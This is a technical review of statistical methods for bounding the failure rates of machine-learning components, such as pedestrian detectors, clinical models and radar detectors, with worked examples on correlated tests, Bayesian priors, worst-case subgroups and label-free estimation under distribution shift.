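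Extra assumptions about the component can reduce the number of tests needed, but not always by much. *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) assumes that a classifier's internal scores follow a normal distribution, so that the scores of correct answers also carry information about the chance of a wrong one. In a simulation with 200 test cases of one class, the classifier got 3% wrong, and the method gave an upper bound on the failure rate of about 7.3%, including an allowance for the chance that its confidence limits are wrong. An exact binomial bound with the same allowance is about 8.0%, so the assumption lowered the bound only slightly. The assumption also failed for one of the two classes in real breast-cancer data.

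### Correlated samples

The binomial formula counts every test as a separate piece of evidence, but consecutive video frames of one pedestrian, in the same coat and the same light, are nearly the same test. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation ρ. It is 0 if errors within a clip are no more alike than errors in different clips, and 1 if all the frames of a clip succeed or fail together. For n frames in clips of m frames each, the effective sample size is

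n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 clips of 100 frames and a within-clip correlation of 0.2, the 10,000 frames are equivalent to 10,000/20.8, or about 481, independent frames. If the measured recall is 95%, the lower bound drops from 0.946 to about 0.93. At this correlation, a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame has a 24% chance of missing in any other frame of that clip, compared with 5% overall.

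Longer clips barely help, because frames from the same 100 clips are equivalent to at most 500 independent frames, however many testers take. Adding another 100 clips would double the effective sample size to about 962.

Putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula is an approximation, and testers have to estimate ρ from the same clips. It is safer to score each clip as a single pass or failure. A hundred clips without a failure then support a failure rate of at most 3% per clip. Clips from the same street on the same rainy afternoon may also be correlated, in which case the whole afternoon should be scored as one trial.

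### Reused tests, wrong labels and unfamiliar conditions

A 95% bound has a one in twenty chance of being too high. If developers test 20 versions of a detector and release the one with the best score, that version's bound is more likely to be too high, because its score may be partly due to luck. With independent tests, the probability that at least one of the 20 bounds is too high could be as much as 64%. The usual correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the versions, so each gets a bound at 99.75% confidence. For a version that gets 950 out of 1,000 test cases correct, this lowers the bound only slightly, from 0.937 to about 0.928.

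But that correction only works if the developers fixed the list of versions in advance. In practice they look at the images the detector missed, change the training in response, and test again. Nobody can count the versions they might have built if the misses had been different. The simplest remedy is to use a test set the developers haven't seen, and to use it only once.

If 1% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect component appears to fail about 1% of the time. This error is on the safe side, because it makes the component look worse than it is. Label errors can also make a detector look better than it is, if the people who label the images make the same mistakes as the detector. Suppose the labellers marked 1,000 pedestrians and overlooked another 20 in dark clothing, and the detector found 950 of the marked pedestrians but missed all 20 of the others. The test reports a recall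 of 95%, but recall on the full set is 950/1,020, or 93.1%. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt had become whether the test equipment, and whatever judges the answers, can be trusted.

For some components, the correct label for a test case is hard to establish. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can veto a self-driving car's planned move. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. An analyst has to simulate what would have happened if the car had made its planned move, so the label is only as reliable as the simulation.

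Finally, the bound applies only to the mix of conditions that the testers sampled, although they can calculate a separate bound for each condition if they have enough examples of it. The bound also applies to only one version of the component, so retraining the component or changing its decision threshold invalidates the bound.

The 95% confidence figure does not include any of these doubts. In their safety-argument templates for systems that use machine learning, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) have assessors list the reasons a claim might not hold and add the remaining doubt to the statistical doubt. They describe how to calculate this as a research topic. As a rough example, if an assessor is 95% confident in a bound provided that the test was sound, and 90% confident that it was, the overall confidence could be as low as 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%.

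### Updating a prior belief

The cost rule for accepting a component uses the probability that this particular component falls short, which a confidence level doesn't give. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a prior, a distribution that describes what they believed before the test.

A beta prior makes the calculation easy. If the prior for a detector's recall is Beta(a, b), and the detector finds s pedestrians and misses f, the updated distribution is Beta(a + s, b + f). With the prior Beta(1, 1), which treats every recall from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 950 successes in 1,000 give a 5% quantile of 0.937, the same as the exact bound to three decimal places. The probability that the recall is below 0.90 is then less than one in a million. After 95 successes in 100, that probability is 5.4%, which is far too high to accept the detector if a false acceptance is 99 times as bad as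 a false rejection.

The same update gives a forecast for the next batch. The number of successes in that batch follows a beta-binomial distribution, which combines uncertainty about the recall with chance variation in the batch. After 950 successes in 1,000, the assessor can be 95% sure that the detector will find at least 91 of the next 100 pedestrians, a rate of 0.91, compared with the bound of 0.937 on its long-run recall.

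A stronger prior has the same effect as adding passed tests to the data. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes almost 3,000 passes with the flat prior, but only about 1,000 with a prior equivalent to 2,000 earlier passes. The assessor then has to justify assuming those 2,000 passes.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can justify a full prior distribution, but they may be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this component fails less than once in 10,000 uses." Conservative Bayesian inference starts from such a partial belief, considers every prior consistent with it, and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the test. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed an early version for claims based on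 an expert's stated confidence.

Suppose the assessor has prior confidence a that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most b, a less demanding limit. The component then passes n tests. The most sceptical prior puts all of the probability a exactly at ε, where a good component is most likely to have failed by now, and the rest just above b, where a bad one is most likely to have survived. The resulting confidence in the claim is

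a(1 − ε)ⁿ / [a(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The table shows how many passes are needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000, given a prior belief about a rate of one in 10,000.

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Passes needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The zero-failure rule requires 2,995 tests. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence therefore gains nothing from the prior, while one who starts with 90% needs nearly three quarters fewer tests. At 95%, the prior alone is enough. The method makes no unstated assumptions about the shape of the prior, but it provides no way to check whether the 90% is justified. The limit on ultra-high reliability also still applies. If both rates are a million times smaller, an assessor with 90% prior confidence still needs about 830 million tests.

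"Conservative" here means the worst case given a particular belief, statistical model and claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress this dependence in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, and their 2026 paper shows how badly such conservatism can mislead. The monitor in the 2026 paper can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Whether the log records the type of failure makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it makes a very large difference after a single failure.

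An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred can regain 95% confidence after a finite number of further successes. This can change if the assessor also knows that the failure was a missed danger. If the assessor has assumed only that the total failure rate can't be zero, then under the most sceptical prior a good monitor never misses a danger and fails only by intervening needlessly. One miss therefore rules out a good monitor, and no number of later successes restores any confidence. If the assessor can also justify a minimum rate for each type of failure, confidence recovers, but slowly. In one example it took about 10¹³ further successes, a thousand times as many as when the type of failure was ignored. Discarding detail in order to be cautious can therefore lead to a more optimistic answer.

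Salako and Muhammad also modelled an assessor who is not certain that successive outcomes are independent, by letting the chance of a failure depend on the previous outcome. Confidence that the failure rate is below 1% grows with each success at first, but later declines and eventually approaches zero. This happens because an unreliable component could also produce a long run of successes if it happened to stay in easy conditions, and the longer the run, the better this explanation fits the most sceptical prior. More driving of the same kind can't rule out this explanation, so the assessor needs evidence that the conditions varied.

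### Weighting failures by how the component is used

A prior has to come from somewhere, and a plain test count ignores what testers can learn by probing a component around each example. A group led from the University of Liverpool tried to use such evidence. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each. One is the probability Opᵢ that an input in actual use falls in cell i. The other is the probability λᵢ that the component misclassifies an input from that cell. The overall failure rate is then

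λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

The cells must be small enough that all inputs in a cell share the same true label. The model sets their size from the smallest distance between examples with different labels. It estimates Opᵢ by smoothing the density of data collected in operation, and λᵢ by drawing random inputs within the cell and counting the errors. It then combines the uncertainty in both estimates into an upper bound on λ.

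In the simplest trial, a classifier sorted points on a square into two classes, with the square divided into 62,500 cells. The average failure rate across cells was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fell in it raised the rate to 0.49%, because the classifier made most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common. The method's main attraction is that a weak spot counts for more if the component often receives inputs there.

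However, the ordinary test error was 1.80%, more than three times the model's estimate. One likely reason is that most cells contain no labelled example, so the model labels them by a majority vote of the classifier's own answers. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the model counts it as right. The published upper bound, also 0.49%, is doubtful too, because it follows from the model's formula only if the column of variances contains standard deviations. If the column does contain variances, the bound should be about 0.88%, still only half the test error.

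Images have too many possible cells to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the density of use in that smaller space, and examine only a random sample of cells. They assume that this sampling is the only important source of error. They also assume that the collected data represent actual use, although they admit that developers usually balance training data across classes.

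They applied this version to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. A hazard analysis showed how a misclassified object could lead to a collision, and they used a fault tree (a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident) to turn the tolerable risk of a collision into a limit for the classifier. They proposed human divers' performance as the benchmark for that risk, but found that the statistics were lacking. The estimates did help to compare versions of the classifier. Training on deliberately disturbed images lowered the estimated failure rate for the underwater vehicle. For a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the same training cut the detector's average precision on test images from 0.98 to about 0.81, and according to the model, this loss could outweigh the gain in robustness.

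## Finding and bounding the worst situation or group

A detector can meet its overall requirement and still miss most pedestrians in fog, because fog is too rare to affect the average much. If assessors can name the situations that matter, they can count the failures in each one separately. These counts are often small, and the lowest of many scores is partly due to bad luck. If assessors can't name the situations in advance, they can estimate how the component performs on its worst 10% of cases, or some other percentage.

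### A separate count for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, describe a method that keeps a separate record for every situation within a component's operating conditions. Engineers choose a few features of the surroundings, such as rain, wind and time of day, and list the possible values of each. Every combination of values is a situation, so three features with two values each give eight situations. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within a situation.

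It then counts r successes and s failures in each situation. The counts can come from tests or from "shadow mode", in which the component runs in a real vehicle without controlling anything. Three numbers that add up to 1 summarize them:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The expected success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty, or (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). This is the ordinary Bayesian update from a flat prior, applied to each situation separately.

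To get an overall success rate, the method weights each situation's rate by how often the situation occurs, as Dong and colleagues do with their small cells.

Sometimes the vehicle can't determine with certainty which situation it is in. If it assigns a probability of 80% to clear weather and 20% to fog, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for clear weather and 0.2 to the record for fog. This rule underestimates the failure rate in the harder situation, because a failure is itself evidence of fog. If the detector misses 35% of pedestrians in clear weather and 75% in fog, a miss raises the probability of fog from 20% to about 35%, but the method still adds only 0.2 of a failure to the record for fog. Herd and colleagues ran a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials, and the estimates converged on the true rates. However, the simulation included no uncertainty about the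 situation, so it did not test this rule.

### Five detections in 22 cases

Herd and colleagues then applied the method to a YOLOv12 detector, using BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images labeled by weather and time of day. The table gives some of their counts for people in the 10,000 validation images, with exact binomial intervals added.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty | Exact 95% interval |
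|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 | 0.64–0.66 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.08–0.45 |

The pooled recall of 0.653 gives no hint of the result in fog, which is the best argument for counting by situation.

Herd and colleagues say that a situation calls for a better model if recall is clearly too low, and for more testing if recall looks adequate but the uncertainty is high. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, but the counts don't support this. Even the top of the exact interval, 0.45, is far below the detector's recall in clear daylight. If the true recall in fog at dawn or dusk were 0.65, the chance of five or fewer detections in 22 would be about 1 in 16,000. There is already enough evidence of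 a shortfall, though more testing would show how large it is.

Several of the 22 people may have appeared in the same image. Even if they counted as only 12 independent cases, with three detections, the interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.57.

The misreading probably comes from the uncertainty figure, which depends only on the number of cases. With 22 cases it is always 0.083, but the width of the exact interval for recall is 0.38 after 5 detections, 0.44 after 11 and 0.15 after 22. Four times as many cases also cut the figure to about a quarter, but only halve the width of an interval. An uncertainty of 0.083 therefore doesn't mean that recall is known to within eight percentage points, and a high value doesn't mean that the question is open.

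The same problem affects the overall estimate. Herd and colleagues combine the situations into a recall of 0.6532, the same as the pooled figure, but with 21 times the uncertainty. They conclude that the pooled estimate can be overconfident. The 95% range widens by a smaller factor, from about 1.2 points to about 5.5, and the pooled interval is probably not too narrow for average recall. If the images are a random sample of future use, each person in them is a draw from the same mix of situations, and the binomial interval for the average is correct. That interval fails if the mix changes or the cases are not independent, but the extra uncertainty doesn't measure either of these problems.

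### Wrongly labelled situations

If someone labels a clear day as fog, its easy cases count towards the results for fog. Herd and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by moving up to half of the clear-daytime cases into other situations. The results for a situation with many cases of its own changed moderately, while those for fog at dawn or dusk were sensitive to even small amounts of mislabelling.

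Mislabelling 1% of the clear-daytime cases as fog adds about 42 people to the fog record, of whom the detector found about 27. The record then shows 32 detections in 64 cases. Expected recall doubles from 0.25 to 0.50, and the top of the exact interval rises from 0.45 to 0.63, so most of the evidence of a shortfall disappears. The paper reports that uncertainty rises as more cases are mislabelled, which would at least be a warning, but by its own formula the uncertainty for fog falls, in this example from 0.083 to 0.030. Someone therefore needs to check the labels for a rare and dangerous situation by hand, which is feasible because it has few cases.

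Dividing the data more finely leaves fewer examples in each situation. Ten features with three values each give 59,049 situations, most of them with little or no data. Coarser divisions can hide a weakness, such as missing pedestrians in dark clothing at night. Counting misses also gives each one equal weight, although missing a nearby pedestrian in full view is more dangerous than missing a distant one behind a parked car.

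### The lowest of many scores

Suppose testers measure a detector on 20 groups of 100 pedestrians, and its true recall is 0.95 in every group. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 measured recalls will average about 0.91, and in about one such test in five, at least one group will score below 0.90.

The most extreme of several estimates tends to be exaggerated, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. It affects developers who release the best-scoring of 20 versions of a model. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes it for clinical trials, where researchers search for the patients on whom a treatment works unusually well or badly. An ordinary confidence interval for the group with the most extreme estimate contains the true value less often than it should.

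Whether the bounds need correcting for the number of groups depends on the claim. To claim that every group meets the requirement, assessors can calculate an ordinary 95% lower bound on each group's recall and use the lowest. This needs no correction, however many groups there are, because the lowest bound can exceed the recall of the truly worst group only if that group's own bound is too high, which happens at most 5% of the time.

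The drawback of this approach is false rejections. With 100 cases, a group needs at least 96 detections for its lower bound to reach 0.90. A group with a true recall of 0.95 gets that many only 44% of the time, so 20 such groups would almost never all pass. With 1,000 cases in each group, all 20 would nearly always pass.

Assessors do need a correction if they use the results to choose among groups, for example by approving the component only for groups whose lower bound is high enough. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) gives the extreme case, again for clinical trials. If m groups tie for the largest true effect, an uncorrected lower bound for the group that looks best holds with probability (1 − α)ᵐ, where 1 − α is the bound's stated confidence. With 20 groups and 95% bounds, the probability is 36%. If assessors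 instead name the lowest-scoring group as deficient, its uncorrected upper bound will fall below its true performance more often than the stated confidence implies.

### The price of a correction

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which developers also need when they pick the best of 20 versions. With 20 groups, testers compute each bound at 99.75% confidence, so that all 20 hold together with at least 95% confidence. For a group with 95 detections in 100 cases, the lower bound drops from 0.898 to 0.856, so the gap between the measured recall and the bound grows from about 5 points to 9. In larger groups, the gap grows by a factor of about 1.7, and testers need almost three times as many cases to bring it back to its original size. With 200 groups, the factor is only about 2.1.

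The fog result still holds after this correction. Five kinds of weather and three times of day make 15 situations. Correcting for 15 comparisons raises the top of the interval for fog at dawn or dusk from 0.45 to about 0.56, which is still well below 0.65.

Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, as "children" and "children at night" do, because their errors tend to be correlated. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) account for this by repeatedly drawing a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, and recalculating every group's score. Each time, they record the largest amount by which any group's new score exceeds its original one, after scaling for group size. The 95% quantile of these amounts sets a margin that makes all the lower bounds hold simultaneously in large samples. Scaling slightly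 loosened the bounds for the very largest groups, but without it only the largest groups had useful bounds.

Cherian and Candès flag groups that may have a problem using a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected share of flags that are wrong. They accept the weaker guarantee because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a false certificate. They audited COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, on 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, with the expected share of wrong flags limited to 10%. A safety assessor could use such flags to decide where to collect more data, but should not treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a group is safe.

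Another approach is to use evidence from related groups. A regression can estimate one effect for fog and another for dusk, then combine them to predict recall in fog at dusk. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 cases. *SureMap* (2024) extends the idea to several clients testing the same model on their own data. These methods work best when groups resemble one another, which is the assumption a worst-case assessor has most reason to doubt. If fog and low light together reduce recall much more than their separate effects suggest, the regression pulls the recall estimate for that combination up towards those for the other groups.

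Corrections for selection bias can also go too far. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that removing the bias usually makes an estimate more variable, and that some methods produce intervals wider than necessary. It is often better to avoid the bias by choosing a few groups in advance from the hazard analysis, or by finding the worst group in one half of the data and measuring it in the other.

### The worst share of cases

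Sometimes nobody knows which groups to check. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) describe a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone. They therefore ask how badly a model could do on any group that makes up at least a chosen share of the population.

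Let Z stand for the attributes that may define a group, such as weather or age, and let μ(Z) be the component's expected loss given those attributes. For a detector the loss can be 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, so μ(Z) is a miss rate. The worst group with a share of at least a consists of the cases with the highest μ(Z), and its average loss is

W(a) = min over η of { η + (1/a) × E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] }

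The best η is the value of μ(Z) that separates the worst share a from the rest. The formula adds this threshold to the average amount by which the worst cases exceed it. Finance has long used the same tail average to measure the risk of large losses.

Suppose a detector misses 3% of pedestrians on clear days (60% of all pedestrians), 6% on clear nights (25%), 12% in rain (10%) and 30% in fog (5%). The worst group making up 20% of pedestrians contains everyone in fog, everyone in rain and a fifth of those on clear nights. The threshold is 0.06, so the formula gives this group a miss rate of 0.06 + 5 × (0.05 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.06) = 0.15.

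| Share of cases | Miss rate in the worst group | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 9% | 0.91 |
| 20% | 15% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.79 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.70 |

If the requirement is a recall of 0.90, the same detector passes at a share of 50% and fails at 20%.

The choice of attributes in Z matters as much as the size of the share. If Z included the outcome itself, the worst 5% of cases would all be misses and recall would be zero, even for a detector that missed at random. But if Z leaves out fog, the averages for day and night hide the poor results in fog.

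### Estimating the worst share from test data

Testers observe hits and misses, not the underlying rate μ(Z), so they have to estimate it. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, do this with a second model. They split the test cases into several parts. For each part, they use the other parts to train a model that predicts the loss from the attributes, and to estimate the threshold η. Cases whose predicted loss is above the threshold form the worst group. With hᵢ = 1 for a selected case and 0 for any other, and ℓᵢ for its actual loss, the estimate simplifies to the average over all cases of

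η + hᵢ(ℓᵢ − η) / a

If the selected cases make up exactly the share a, this is their average actual loss. The second model only chooses the cases, so errors in its predicted losses don't enter the result directly.

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ/√N, where N is the number of test cases and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity being averaged. Smaller worst-case shares give wider intervals because fewer cases determine the result. With 10,000 pedestrians in the example above, the interval is about ±2.6 percentage points for the worst 10% and ±0.5 for the overall miss rate.

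This interval allows for sampling error, but it relies on the second model approaching the true rates quickly enough as data accumulate. If the model chooses the wrong cases, the group it finds is less bad than the true worst one. The estimate then tends to be too optimistic, which is the more dangerous error for a safety decision. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that this can happen when the group's share is small, because the model may smooth over a rare region of high loss.

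Li, Namkoong and Xia raise another objection. They argue that the proof behind the interval is wrong because it treats the threshold η as a separately estimated quantity, and they propose a variant that finds the threshold by minimization. But a small error in η cancels in the original formula. Raising η slightly adds the same amount to every case and subtracts 1/a times that amount from each case in the selected share a, so the average doesn't change. For the estimate, this objection therefore seems to matter less than the risk of choosing the wrong cases.

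### A test on two hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. From records of 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital (hospital A), they set aside 10,000 patients for the evaluation. They wanted to know how the model would perform if doctors ordered a laboratory test more or less often while the patients stayed the same. So they required the worst group to have the same mix of demographics and disease as the full sample, and let only the pattern of test orders vary. The threshold η then differs from one kind of patient to another.

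Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, which had similar patients. When the worst group made up 39% of Hospital A's data, its ordering rate was 23%. The model's actual accuracy at Hospital B roughly matched its estimated accuracy on that group and was well inside the 95% interval.

This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison between two hospitals in the same network. Subbaswamy and colleagues also used Hospital B's ordering rate to choose the 39% share. Someone who didn't know that rate would have had a curve of possible accuracies and no way to pick a point on it. Accuracy is also a weak measure here. Only 2.1% of Hospital A's patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right for 97.9% of them.

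### Choosing the share

One way to choose the share is to use the size of a group that must be safe. For warfarin, Li, Namkoong and Xia used the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, about 5% of the data. At that share, the models' losses were up to six times their average. This choice also protects other groups of at least the same size, but not smaller ones.

Another option is to fix the largest acceptable loss and report the smallest share at which the component still meets it. In the detector example, a maximum miss rate of 10% gives a share of about 43%, so a group that makes up a third of pedestrians could have a higher miss rate. Someone still has to decide whether 43% is good enough, but the figure shows how much protection the component offers.

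The method may be more useful for comparing components than for predicting their accuracy. Li, Namkoong and Xia compared four models that classify land use in satellite images. All were about 60% accurate on images from before 2014. The model with the best worst-group loss, which was not the one with the best average loss, was the most accurate of the four on images from 2016 to 2018. Its accuracy was 56% overall, against 51–53% for the others, and 38% in Africa, against 31–33%. The older data were enough to choose the right model, but not to establish how far its accuracy would fall.

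The share of cases where a model performs worst is hard to act on until somebody can describe which cases are in it. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, added this step for a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The model's chance of ranking a patient who deteriorates above one who doesn't was 0.986 over 60,998 hospital stays and 0.919 in the worst 5%. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to describe the worst 10% by rules. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 13 groups remained clearly below the chosen threshold of 0.944. The lowest, at 0.81, was a group of 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease.

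The correction covers the rules that were tested, but the same patients were used to find and test those rules, so the lowest figures are probably somewhat too low. The search can also miss groups. In simulations with one planted weak group, it found that group 83% of the time, compared with 95% for a slower exhaustive search. Neither method can find a group that is missing from the data.

### When the worst shift for accuracy is harmless

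All of these methods look for the conditions in which a component makes the most errors, but those may not be the conditions in which its errors do the most harm. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, give the example of an emergency room with a limited supply of a treatment. Some patients have outcomes that are very hard to predict but almost never need the treatment. Others are easier to predict, but their needs vary widely. A search for the lowest accuracy selects a case where most patients are from the first group, for whom any allocation works well. Allocation is harder when many patients are from the second group, because a small error in ranking can send the treatment to the wrong person.

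The loss therefore depends on who arrives together and can't be calculated one patient at a time. Ren and colleagues define it as the difference between the result of the decision and the best result possible with perfect knowledge. They then search for the worst shift in two stages, first changing the mix of people within each cohort, such as one day's arrivals, and then changing how often each cohort occurs, with a limit on both changes.

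They tested this on US census data, with each state as a cohort. In one task, a model predicted whose income was below $50,000, and a decision-maker gave a fixed number of grants to the people the model ranked as most likely to be poor. On average, the worst shift for the model's accuracy caused only 14% of the loss caused by the worst shift for the grants. Someone who had checked only the worst shift for accuracy would have greatly underestimated how badly the programme could go. The results also differed between decision rules, so an assessor who changes the rule has to repeat the search.

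The search is limited as a safety bound because it is approximate and gives no confidence interval. It is guaranteed to reach only about 37% of the true maximum, although in small trials with eight people per cohort it usually exceeded 80% of the value that a standard solver found. Any shortfall makes the worst case look milder than it is.

A pedestrian detector's errors also differ in importance, even though it makes separate decisions rather than dividing a fixed supply. Its recall may be lowest for distant people at night, many of whom the car will never come near. A smaller drop in recall for children close to the road could cause more deaths. If assessors weight each miss by whether it would have changed the braking and how serious the result would have been, they can use the same tail average to find the group facing the most harm.

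## Bounding error in new conditions from unlabelled data

Finding a component's worst situation or group takes labelled examples, and operators who move a component to a new place seldom have them. A vehicle fleet that enters a new city can record thousands of street images in a day, but someone has to mark the pedestrians before anyone can count how many the component missed. In a hospital, the correct label may not be known until months later, when the patient has recovered or died. Unlabelled inputs still show how the new conditions differ from the old ones. With an added assumption, operators can also use them to estimate the error or even bound it.

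### Why the inputs alone are not enough

Suppose a blood test is positive for 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. At one hospital, 10% of patients have the disease. A component that diagnoses the disease whenever the test is positive is wrong for 10% of patients there. At a second hospital, half of patients test positive, and nobody yet knows who has the disease.

Perhaps half of the second hospital's patients have the disease, and the test works as before. The component is then still wrong for 10% of patients. Statisticians call this label shift, in which the frequency of each correct answer changes but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. Or perhaps patients with a given test result are as likely to be ill as they were at the first hospital, where only half of those who tested positive were ill. The component is then wrong for about 26% of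 patients. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each answer for a given input stays the same.

Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, give a similar example and prove more generally that nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in new conditions unless the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible relation between the new inputs and their correct answers. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

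Collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't help. In a closely related proof, *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a larger unlabelled sample describes the inputs more precisely but cannot show how the labels relate to them. That relation can change while the inputs stay the same, for example when a hospital adopts a treatment that saves most patients in a group that used to do badly. Any statistic calculated from the inputs then behaves exactly as before. When *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated such changes, all of its warning indicators stayed at exactly zero.

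If covariate shift is a reasonable assumption, assessors can use importance weighting, which counts each old labelled case in proportion to how common its inputs are in the new conditions relative to the old. In the blood-test example, each patient with a positive result counts 2.8 times and each with a negative result 0.6 times, which gives the error of 26%. The method has no cases to reweight for new inputs, such as images of snow, if the old data contain nothing similar. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a change in population and a fault in the data can occur together, whereas most estimators assume a single source of change. For instance, the second hospital's patients might be older and its laboratory might report results in different units.

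### Estimates from the component's confidence

Most classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the highest is the classifier's confidence. If the probabilities are calibrated, the average confidence over a batch equals the expected accuracy. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) found that average confidence overestimated the accuracy of image classifiers, because their confidence tends to stay high on unfamiliar images that they get wrong.

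Guillory and colleagues proposed predicting accuracy on new data from the change in a classifier's average confidence, rather than from the average confidence itself. For example, if a classifier is 95% accurate on old data and its average confidence falls from 98% there to 90% on new data, average confidence puts the new accuracy at 90%. The difference of confidences subtracts the eight-point drop from the known accuracy, which gives 87%. They also used this difference in a regression fitted to artificially altered images. The regression cut the prediction error by nearly half on image collections that differed for natural reasons.

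Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, estimates accuracy by counting confident answers instead of averaging confidence scores. For a classifier that is 95% accurate on old data, they find the threshold that 95% of its old confidence scores exceed. If 85% of the scores on new data exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 85%. In Garg and colleagues' tests, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method works as long as the share of answers below the threshold keeps matching the share of wrong answers, which nobody can check without labels for the new data.

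### Radar detection in rough seas

Confidence measures can fail to detect that a component has begun to give almost every input the same answer. Suppose 30% of a radar detector's training echoes came from ships or buoys and the rest were clutter (reflections from the waves). In rough weather, the detector labels every echo as clutter with 99% confidence, so the error estimated from its average confidence is 1%.

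Optimal transport matches the detector's outputs to the expected mix of labels so that the average distance between them is as small as possible. An output of "99% clutter" is 0.01 from a clutter label and 0.99 from a target label. If every output is "99% clutter" and 30% of the labels must be targets, the average distance is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.30. This gives an estimated error of about 30%, which is correct if targets are as common as before.

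In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on measurements from a coastal radar in Shandong, China. The data came in 71 hourly groups, recorded over three days in seas of varying roughness. They trained eight detectors, each on one group, and estimated each detector's error on the other 70. To keep the many easy groups from dominating the result, they averaged the estimation errors within bands of similar true error and then across the bands.

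With two classes, target and clutter, the confidence-based methods were off by 27 to 32 percentage points on this measure. Optimal transport was off by 3.8 points, and a version that counts the matches above a cost threshold, much as thresholded confidence counts scores, was off by 2.2. With five classes, the confidence-based methods were off by 31 to 38 points, and the two transport methods by 9.5 and 6.2.

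These are large improvements, but the method assumes that class proportions stay the same. Of the four targets, two were fixed buoys and one was a simulated echo that the researchers had added, so the proportions probably varied little. They are not that stable for a radar that watches for intruders. If targets rise from 10% to 30% of echoes and the detector misses all the extra ones, its outputs still match the old proportions, so the estimated error is close to zero when the true error is 20%. The method also estimates the error without giving an upper bound. Zang and colleagues prove only that the basic version's estimate is at least half the distance between the predicted and true class proportions.

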